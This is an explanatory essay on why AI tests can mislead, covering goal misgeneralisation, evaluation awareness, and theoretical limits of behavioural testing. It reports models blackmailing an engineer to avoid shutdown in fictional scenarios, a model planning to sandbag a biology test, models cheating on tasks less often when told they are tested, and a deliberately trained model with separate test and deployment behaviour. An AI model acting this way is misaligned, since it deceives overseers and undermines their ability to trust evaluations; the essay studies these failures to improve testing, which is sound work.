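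Their tests of models without this special training gave mixed results. When OLMo-2-7B judged whether short messages were positive or negative, swapping in another subject's pattern lowered its accuracy from 85% to 48%. On E-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 61% to 46%. But the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, fell only from 84% to 81% on E-SNLI.

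Newer models still occasionally make this kind of mistake. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, they answered an altered puzzle with the solution to the well-known version.

### When the test guides the training

Besides measuring finished models, developers use tests to decide which training data to keep and which version of a model to release. In each decision they favour whatever raises the score, and a score can rise for reasons other than ability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

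A simple calculation shows how the two can come apart. Write a version's score as S = A + E, where A is its ability and E is everything that helps only on this test, such as a habit of answering in the expected format. Suppose that A and E vary independently between versions, both along a bell curve, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_E. If a developer picks a version for its high score, the expected share of its lead that comes from ability is

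σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

If σ_A is 1 point and σ_E is 2 points, the share is 1/5. The best of 100 versions would on average score about 5.6 points above the typical version, but only about 1.1 of those points would come from greater ability.

The damage depends on how large E is. The rebuilt test suggests that years of choosing image classifiers by their ImageNet scores did little harm, so E was probably small there. E can grow larger when a developer trains a model on cases written to resemble the test.

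One way to limit E is to aim for several different tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks whose names they knew but whose questions they never saw.

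The scoring rewarded broad improvement. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

c = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 0% has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, while one that achieves 50% on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. An agent therefore gains nothing by neglecting a benchmark.

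For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also improved results on an additional benchmark hidden from the agents. If the methods had been equally likely to improve or worsen those results, all ten would have improved about once in a thousand times. Results also improved in almost every case in longer test conversations, where another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work on just one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

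This is encouraging evidence that optimizing for tests can improve performance beyond those tests, at least when they differ from one another. But beating an untrained model on the hidden benchmark is a low bar, because the methods could do so and still improve the hidden results much less than the visible ones.

### The right reward and the wrong aim

A system that has learned the wrong rule may do its task badly in a new setting, or it may stay competent but do something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation.

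One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers trained agents, programs that choose actions, by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that went for the coin and one that just kept moving right would earn the same reward.

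The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. In another version, the agent could pass through the wall at the end, and it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. This suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall where the coin used to be. It still picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

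Langosco and colleagues call the purpose of the training the intended objective, R, and the purpose that the agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective, R′. Their definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path τ must be better explained by some goal than by unoptimised behaviour:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over agents with different possible goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over "devices" that follow fixed habits without a goal. In a small grid world where the researchers could calculate both, a path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. That probability was 7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed. These calculations quickly become infeasible in larger settings, so the evidence for CoinRun is the agents'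 behaviour.

The reward was correct, which separates goal misgeneralisation from the better-known problem of rewarding the wrong thing. A developer could check the reward function line by line and find no fault. The developer could not detect the problem from the agent's score on the ordinary levels either, because an agent that had learned to go for the coin would score just as well.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued to learn in the changed levels without being told when it had earned a reward. This agent also learned to pursue the coin.

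The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game. In a maze where an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a gradually larger area around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. All these remedies require researchers to know what to vary, which is easy when they fixed the coin's position themselves.

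### Blackmail tests and ethical advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix a related problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in pursuit of a goal. In one scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and some models then blackmailed him.

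The company had trained these models to behave well mostly in ordinary conversations, where they had no tools for acting on their own. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in situations this training did not cover, a model fell back on what it had learned from earlier training on large amounts of text, and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

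The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only responses in which the model did nothing harmful. They also tried training on responses in which the model explained its ethical reasons, and on a different set of conversations in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, often words or parts of words.

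| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even on scenarios very similar to the examples. Adding the reasons for the action brought most of the improvement. A set of conversations in which the model gave advice worked as well as the largest test-like set with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own in those conversations.

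The two kinds of training differed more clearly outside the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of those audits. For this reason they consider test-like training risky: it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. (It could also teach a model to recognise the test.)

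Giving reasons doesn't fully explain why some training generalised better, because the larger test-like set also gave reasons and did less well in the audits than the advice set. The advice responses had also been through an extra step, in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Good reasoning and a setting unlike the test both seem to have mattered, but the published comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

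Other results suggest that broader training generalises to more situations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to conversations where the tools were of no use, and made the instructions more varied. Test results then improved faster. Variety helped, as it did with the randomly placed coins, but in this case nobody had a simple account of which feature needed to vary.

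A comparison of two released models supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

The blackmail is a less clear case of goal misgeneralisation. The models were competent, and their written reasoning sometimes described blackmail as wrong before putting the assigned goal first. But moving the coin revealed a consistent tendency to go right, whereas the blackmail tests do not establish that the models pursued one particular aim across situations. A model that treated the scenario as a story and played a part in it could behave the same way.

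Examples of good behaviour can leave a model's values underspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed, because the examples fitted both sets of values. Developers can use such documents to influence how a model generalises, but they may not be able to tell from examples of good conduct alone which values a model has learned.

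### From how to how often

These experiments show how a system can pass a test and then behave differently, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose or built situations in which the rival rules would give different answers. In the cow example, the background classifier's error rate equals the share of animals on unusual ground. If that share is 3% in actual use, the background classifier's error rate is only one percentage point higher than the shape classifier's. If the share is 30%, the difference is 28 points. Only data from actual use can show what the share is.

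Shortcuts are also easy to blame for any drop in performance after the fact. Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet came from how its creators built the new test, although brittle models would have been a natural explanation.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended, often generalises poorly. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, says that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which make poor generalisation a practical concern. But his judgement is about how training attempts turn out, so it can't be used to estimate the share of a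 deployed model's actions that go wrong. Estimating that share from incidents would require a count of all the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

Kutasov and colleagues found no misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.5 in their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but they say they still cannot rule out scenarios in which it would take harmful action on its own.

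## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

Claude Opus 4.5's clean record in those tests would mean less if the model behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not this changes its behaviour. If it does, the problem is harder to detect than a shortcut. A tester can expose a shortcut by changing the misleading feature, as with the cow on a beach, but a new test won't expose behaviour that depends on being tested if the model can recognise that test too.

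Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Repeating the same test would have produced the same clean result each time. Tests of an AI system can mislead in the same way if its behaviour varies with signs that it is being tested, even if the system, like Volkswagen's software, has no beliefs or desires.

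A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On a capability test, it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A success still proves that the model has a capability, but a failure is even weaker evidence than usual that it lacks one, and good behaviour is even weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

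In one transcript that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of whether it would deliberately underperform, and it answered correctly. Someone who saw only the answers could not have told what it would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

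### What a thousand clean tests are worth

Kovařík and colleagues consider a hypothetical coding assistant. Its developer thinks it equally likely that the assistant is aligned and always writes secure code, or that it is misaligned and puts a security flaw into 1% of its work. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no flaws.

If a misaligned assistant treats tests like any other work and has a 1% chance of failing each one, it passes all 1,000 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. An aligned assistant always passes. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, passing every test therefore lowers them to about 1 to 23,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and behaves well in it, it passes as reliably as an aligned one, and the odds stay even however many tests it passes.

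If the assistant recognises a share r of the 1,000 tests, only the other (1 − r) × 1,000 provide any information.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| Half | 500 | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 100 | 27% |
| 99 in 100 | 10 | 47% |
| All | 0 | 50% |

If the assistant recognises nine in ten tests, the developer could make up the loss by running ten times as many, but only if the assistant recognises tests at random. It might instead recognise exactly the kinds of test in which it would otherwise misbehave. Running more tests of those kinds would then not reveal the misbehaviour, even if the assistant recognised few tests overall.

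The calculation also assumes that the 1% is fixed. Kovařík and colleagues next suppose that the assistant can't tell tests from real work at all, but chooses its own rate of misbehaviour, p, so as to get as many flaws as possible into 10,000 real tasks. It then maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

The best p is 1/1,001, at which the assistant passes all the tests 37% of the time. The probability of misalignment after a clean record is again 27%, by coincidence, though here the assistant can't recognise the tests at all. But it would put only about ten flaws into the 10,000 tasks, compared with 100 at the fixed rate of 1%. Adding tests hardly changes the 37%, but doubling the number of tests would roughly halve the number of flaws. In this model, realistic tests limit the harm a misaligned system does even when they fail to detect it. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating such results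 as facts about real systems, which may sometimes be certain that they are in real use.

### How well models recognise tests

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. A transcript's score is the share of answers that label it a test. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition.

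The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Using the same questions for every model understated the ability of some by up to 0.08. Every model, whichever company had made it, also judged conversations to be more like real use when Claude had written the replies. More importantly, the models were asked about this directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody prompts it.

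To check whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers search its written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Such remarks are usually rare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found some sign of them in 0.2% to 6.1% of answers from six open models on an honesty benchmark. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their instructions, calls the rate "extremely low".

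Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which it voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Its blackmail rate was near zero after it was trained on similar scenarios, but that result may be partly due to the model recognising the test.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues used pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to look for a pattern in the models' internal activity. In all six models, that pattern separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the strength of the pattern on a given question barely predicted whether the model would say it suspected a test. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than for a random pattern.

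A model's remarks about being tested are therefore a poor measure of whether it recognises a test, and they may become less informative if models get better at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) ranks it among the most capable models the company has tested at doing this. The internal signal is also imperfect. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so a pattern that separates the two could partly reflect those differences rather than recognition of a test.

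Anthropic has also developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to the website Live in the Future, one of them found unvoiced awareness of being tested on 26% of coding benchmark problems and 16% of tests involving destructive code, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The last figure matters most because a tool that detected this awareness everywhere would also have detected it in real conversations.

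*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of test awareness of about 29% for the main behavioural tests. It adds that the model clearly voiced this awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to look like tests. This pattern is the unfavourable case from the worked example. Evaluators use extreme scenarios to look for the worst conduct, so a moderate average rate could hide a very high one in the tests that matter most.

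### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. If a model recognised every test but behaved the same regardless, its recognition would not distort the results.

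There is fair evidence that most models have been close to this. In a study the same paper describes, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. In May 2026, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 but "only modest behavioral effects". In June, it described the effects in Claude Sonnet 5 in almost the same words, although that model voiced its awareness significantly more often than earlier ones.

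It's hard to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by comparing transcripts in which it says it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. The scenarios that make a model suspicious are also unusual in other ways that could change its behaviour. Experiments that keep the test the same and alter only the model's recognition of it are more convincing. One method is to weaken the internal pattern associated with being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that this made Claude Mythos Preview more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such changes also affected compliance with harmful requests.

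These interventions can affect more than a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened or weakened their pattern too much, one model returned empty answers. A change in behaviour after a milder intervention could also be partly a side effect.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task with an obvious chance to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57% to 53%. On a separate programming task with real flaws in its grading, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

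The author calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The extra line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well, which is different from the model realising for itself that it is being tested. Still, a 27-point drop in a new model, when its predecessor barely changed, is a good reason not to assume that findings from early 2026 still hold.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for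 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems right. A "concrete choice" could be a decision to refuse a harmful request, or only a different way of wording the refusal, so the 43% is not the share of results that would have come out differently in real use. If it were, and if recognition struck at random, a thousand clean tests would still cut even odds of misalignment to about 1 in 300. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody outside the company can say how far to discount its results.

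Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A theorem about finite tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what behaviour under test can establish even in principle. Call the set of interactions that an evaluation can observe H_E, and let z be any sign available to the system that correlates with being evaluated. The theorem makes three assumptions:

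1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on H_E, which is finite.
2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. Two of the possible systems behave identically on H_E but differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test based on that evaluation can distinguish the two systems. The probability of any transcript depends on the evaluator's moves and the system's responses. The evaluator follows the same protocol for both systems, and by the third assumption the systems' responses have the same probabilities. Any set of results is thus as likely from one system as from the other, however many times the evaluation is repeated.

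The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and it would also apply to two cow classifiers that agree on every test picture. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the assumption plausible for much larger tests. Adding tests would normally reveal a difference between two systems eventually, but a system that responds to signs of testing could keep matching an aligned one on every added test that contains those signs.

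Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". It does not establish how likely the second system is. Two systems can fit the same results even if one was far more probable beforehand, perhaps because ordinary training rarely produces the other. The theorem also does not apply if the evaluator can use evidence from inside the system, or knows enough about how it was built to establish how it behaves outside the tests.

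If nothing the system observes distinguishes tests from real use, its behaviour can't differ between them. A second result in the paper gives a limit for cases close to this:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of action. I is the amount of information the system's observations give about whether it is being tested, and it equals 0.69 if the system can always tell. If the observations let the system guess correctly 55% of the time, I would be about 0.005, so V could be at most 10 percentage points.

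That limit is reassuring about frequent misbehaviour but not rare misbehaviour. If a system behaved perfectly in tests and misbehaved in 1% of real cases, the two rates would differ by only one percentage point, and even a very faint sign that it was being tested would allow that difference. The AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 suggest that the signs in current tests are not faint.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the layouts in "real use" did. One agent was safe with or without guardrails, and another took a dangerous shortcut when they were missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In "real use", the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

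The paper's other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer every prompt with one label when a preamble announced an evaluation, and with another when the preamble announced deployment. The model did this without error on new prompts. An evaluator who always used the first preamble would never have seen the second label.

When the preambles were reworded without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Two-thirds of its answers contained neither label, and 959 of the remaining 960 contained the one for evaluations. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording, which is closer to a shortcut than to recognising a test. Santos-Grueiro deliberately built a model with two modes, which proves that such a model can exist but is not evidence that ordinary training produces one.

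### Tests that are harder to recognise

If signs of testing cause the problem, evaluators can try to remove them. One way is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. If models suspect a test in less than 1% of real conversations, at least 990 of 1,000 such tests would count as evidence, and finding no misbehaviour in them would cut even odds that the model is misaligned to about 1 in 21,000. This works only if the model is no more likely to suspect a test in the altered conversations than in the originals, and if the sample includes situations in which a misaligned system might misbehave.

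Li and colleagues found that rewriting a conversation does not remove every trace of its origin. After a model regenerated the last nine messages, the identity of the model in the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. These traces can bias a comparison between models if all the conversations come from one company's product, though they don't show that models can detect the method. The paper recommends using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

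Evaluators can also make artificial tests more realistic. EvalDetectBench reports how easily models identify each benchmark as a test, so builders can see which ones need work. Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help people write convincing scenarios but also to get better at telling those scenarios from reality, and they leave open which ability will improve faster.

Realistic tests may not be enough if real use contains signs that no test can reproduce. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned system that sometimes gets conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use. If it gets this evidence mainly in tests, it may still misbehave in a test that lacks such evidence, and running more tests can catch the system. If it gets the evidence often enough in real use, its best policy can be to behave well whenever it is unsure, in which case it passes every test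 and running more tests reveals nothing.

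## Is the space of tasks unbounded, and what follows if it is?

A system that recognises tests can pass all of them and still misbehave in use. Some critics of testing argue for a broader conclusion, which would apply even to a system that could not tell a test from real use. A general-purpose system can face far more situations than anyone could try, they say, so testing cannot establish how it will behave. The argument has several versions, most of which share these steps:

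1. The situations that a general-purpose system can face are too numerous to list.
2. Any test covers only a finite number of them.
3. For any set of tested situations, many policies agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. (A policy is a rule that gives the system's behaviour in each situation.)
4. Therefore, the results of a finite test do not determine how the system behaves in other situations.

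With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. If there were one computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had tested a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10¹¹⁰ inputs.

A model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so the task space is unbounded only if conversations or tasks can go on without limit. But even in a finite space, test results don't determine how a system will behave in untested situations. If a system can behave well or badly in each of ten untested situations, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of good and bad behaviour are consistent with the same test results.

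The conclusion in step 4 follows, and few people would dispute it. People disagree about whether good test results are still evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Grue emeralds and truthful models

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous version of the problem in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people examine before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two statements predict different colours for emeralds found later. Goodman concluded that a good fit with the evidence is not enough to make a prediction reasonable, and he tried to work out what else makes it reasonable to expect green emeralds.

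The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the same idea to language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American article summarising his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so only until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. All the data from before that date fit both rules. That date has passed, but the argument also works with a later one.

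Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion than step 4. He says that no research, including research on models' internal workings, can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late to prevent it. He also says a model can face an "uncountably large" number of situations. In the mathematical sense, this is wrong for texts of finite length, which can in principle be numbered one by one, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

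He also points out that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate such conditions and hope that the results carry over. This would be a problem even if there were only ten possible situations and researchers could test nine of them.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, give the argument a mathematical form. They average a learning method's performance over every possible rule connecting inputs to right answers, with all rules weighted equally. On inputs outside the training data, every method then does the same on average as random guessing.

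The same reasoning applies to a test. A system that can behave well or badly in each of ten situations has 1,024 possible policies. If it behaves well in nine of them, two policies remain, one good in the tenth situation and one bad. If all the policies were equally likely before the test, the chance of good behaviour in the tenth situation is still one half. With a million situations, the chance of good behaviour in the last one would still be one half after good results in the other 999,999.

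The objection that Raji, Bender and colleagues made to benchmarks of "general" ability does not depend on whether the space of tasks is unbounded, and a benchmark's builders can answer it by making a narrower claim about what the benchmark measures.

### The gatekeeper and the safe

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related result about computer programs. In its setup, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The programs must never perform one forbidden operation, which the paper compares to opening a safe.

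A gatekeeper that runs each program for a fixed number of steps, H, is easy to defeat. A program can count down from a number d and then open the safe at step 2d + 3, which the test misses whenever 2d + 3 is greater than H. If H is 1,000, d = 499 is enough, because the safe opens at step 1,001. Raising H to a million would not solve the problem, because a program with d = 499,999 opens the safe at step 1,000,001.

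The paper's main theorem covers a much better-equipped gatekeeper, which can read the code and has no time limit. The gatekeeper uses a finite rulebook and approves a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

The proof uses Alan Turing's halting problem. No procedure can confirm, for every computation that runs for ever, that it will never stop. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and opens the safe if it stops. That program is safe exactly when the computation never stops, so a complete rulebook for safe programs would give us a procedure that Turing showed cannot exist. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture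 is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, the paper also shows how to write a safe program that the rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that would get it approved and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would make the program unsafe, so the rulebook cannot approve it, and the program never finds the evidence or opens the safe.

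These programs are designed to defeat the gatekeeper. To check how often ordinary programs do so, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the study, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. No test of 128 steps or more missed any unsafe program of any length. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical", but does not claim that random programs resemble the ones that AI systems write.

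A gatekeeper can also refuse every program it cannot prove safe, as the Linux operating system does with small extension programs. This approach rejects some safe programs too. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens with simple program-like models of three to five states, using a gatekeeper that admitted a model only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The gatekeeper never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew.

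The theorem applies to programs that a language model writes if they can run without limit. It does not apply directly to a single answer from the model, because such an answer always ends. If the programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can classify every one correctly, but for some programs this takes about as long as running them to the limit.

### Bridges, colleagues and computer chips

People rely on finite tests of many things that will face new situations. If a bridge has carried every load so far, its record fits the rule "it holds" and also the rule "it holds until next Tuesday". A colleague's record of honesty fits a similar pair of rules. If past evidence were worthless whenever it fitted more than one rule, nobody could trust bridges or colleagues. This is a good reason to reject the claim that tests provide no evidence about an AI system's future behaviour.

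Arvan's own proposal has the same problem. He suggests controlling AI systems the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it is consistent with deterrence working only until next year.

A defender of the argument can reply that people know more about bridges and colleagues than how these have performed in the past. Engineers know how steel behaves under load, and a bridge does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Colleagues share a biology and much of their experience with the people who trust them. By contrast, nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and training can produce complicated rules that nobody intended.

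This reply is fair, but it implies that what matters is how much people know about the way a system produces its behaviour, rather than the number of situations it could face. For example, a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. No one could test them all, but engineers know the design and can prove things about it. Intel turned to such proofs after a rare division error led it to recall its Pentium chip in 1994.

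### How likely are the rival rules?

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible rule equal weight, but trained systems favour some of the rules that fit their data over others. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that was equally likely to follow any rule that fitted its training pictures would be right on about 0.1% of new ones. The best classifier in the study by Recht and colleagues was right on 72% of their new pictures.

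The fact that two rules fit the same results therefore does not make them equally likely. In Bayesian terms, for two rules R₁ and R₂,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(results | R₁) / P(results | R₂)

If both rules predict the same results, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If "truthful until a date" was a thousand times less likely than "truthful" before testing, it is still a thousand times less likely afterwards. Arvan is right that no observation of a model's behaviour before the date can separate the two rules, but the chance that the model follows the dangerous one could still be very small.

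That chance can stay small even with infinitely many rival rules. Suppose the probability that a model has learned to start lying on day k is 0.01 / 2ᵏ. Every future day has its own rule, but the probabilities add up to only 1%. After ten days of truthfulness, the remaining rules have a total probability of about 0.001%.

These figures are invented, and they would be different for a model that waits for a particular opportunity. Any number of ordinary days without a lie would be consistent with a rule such as "lie once you control the power grid". We would then need to know how likely training is to produce such a rule, and we can't learn that by counting the possible rules.

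Some evidence suggests that training can favour the wrong rule. The CoinRun agents learned to keep moving right, which was at least as simple as going for the coin, so even a strong preference for simple rules would not guarantee the intended one. If harmful and harmless policies give the same test results, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, researchers need other evidence to estimate how likely the harmful ones are. They could look at how the system was trained and, for example, check how often other systems trained in the same way have turned out to follow harmful policies.

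### Possible cases and probable cases

How often a system fails in use depends on how likely users are to enter the inputs it fails on, not on how many inputs are possible or what share of them it handles well. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs are meaningless strings that no user will ever type, so a system could fail on nearly all of them and still serve its users well. A system that handled nearly all possible inputs could still fail on every request for medical advice, because those requests are a tiny fraction of the total.

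A random sample of 1,000 voters measures a party's support to within about three percentage points, whether the country has ten million voters or a billion. The formula for the standard error of a benchmark score likewise has no term for the size of the task space.

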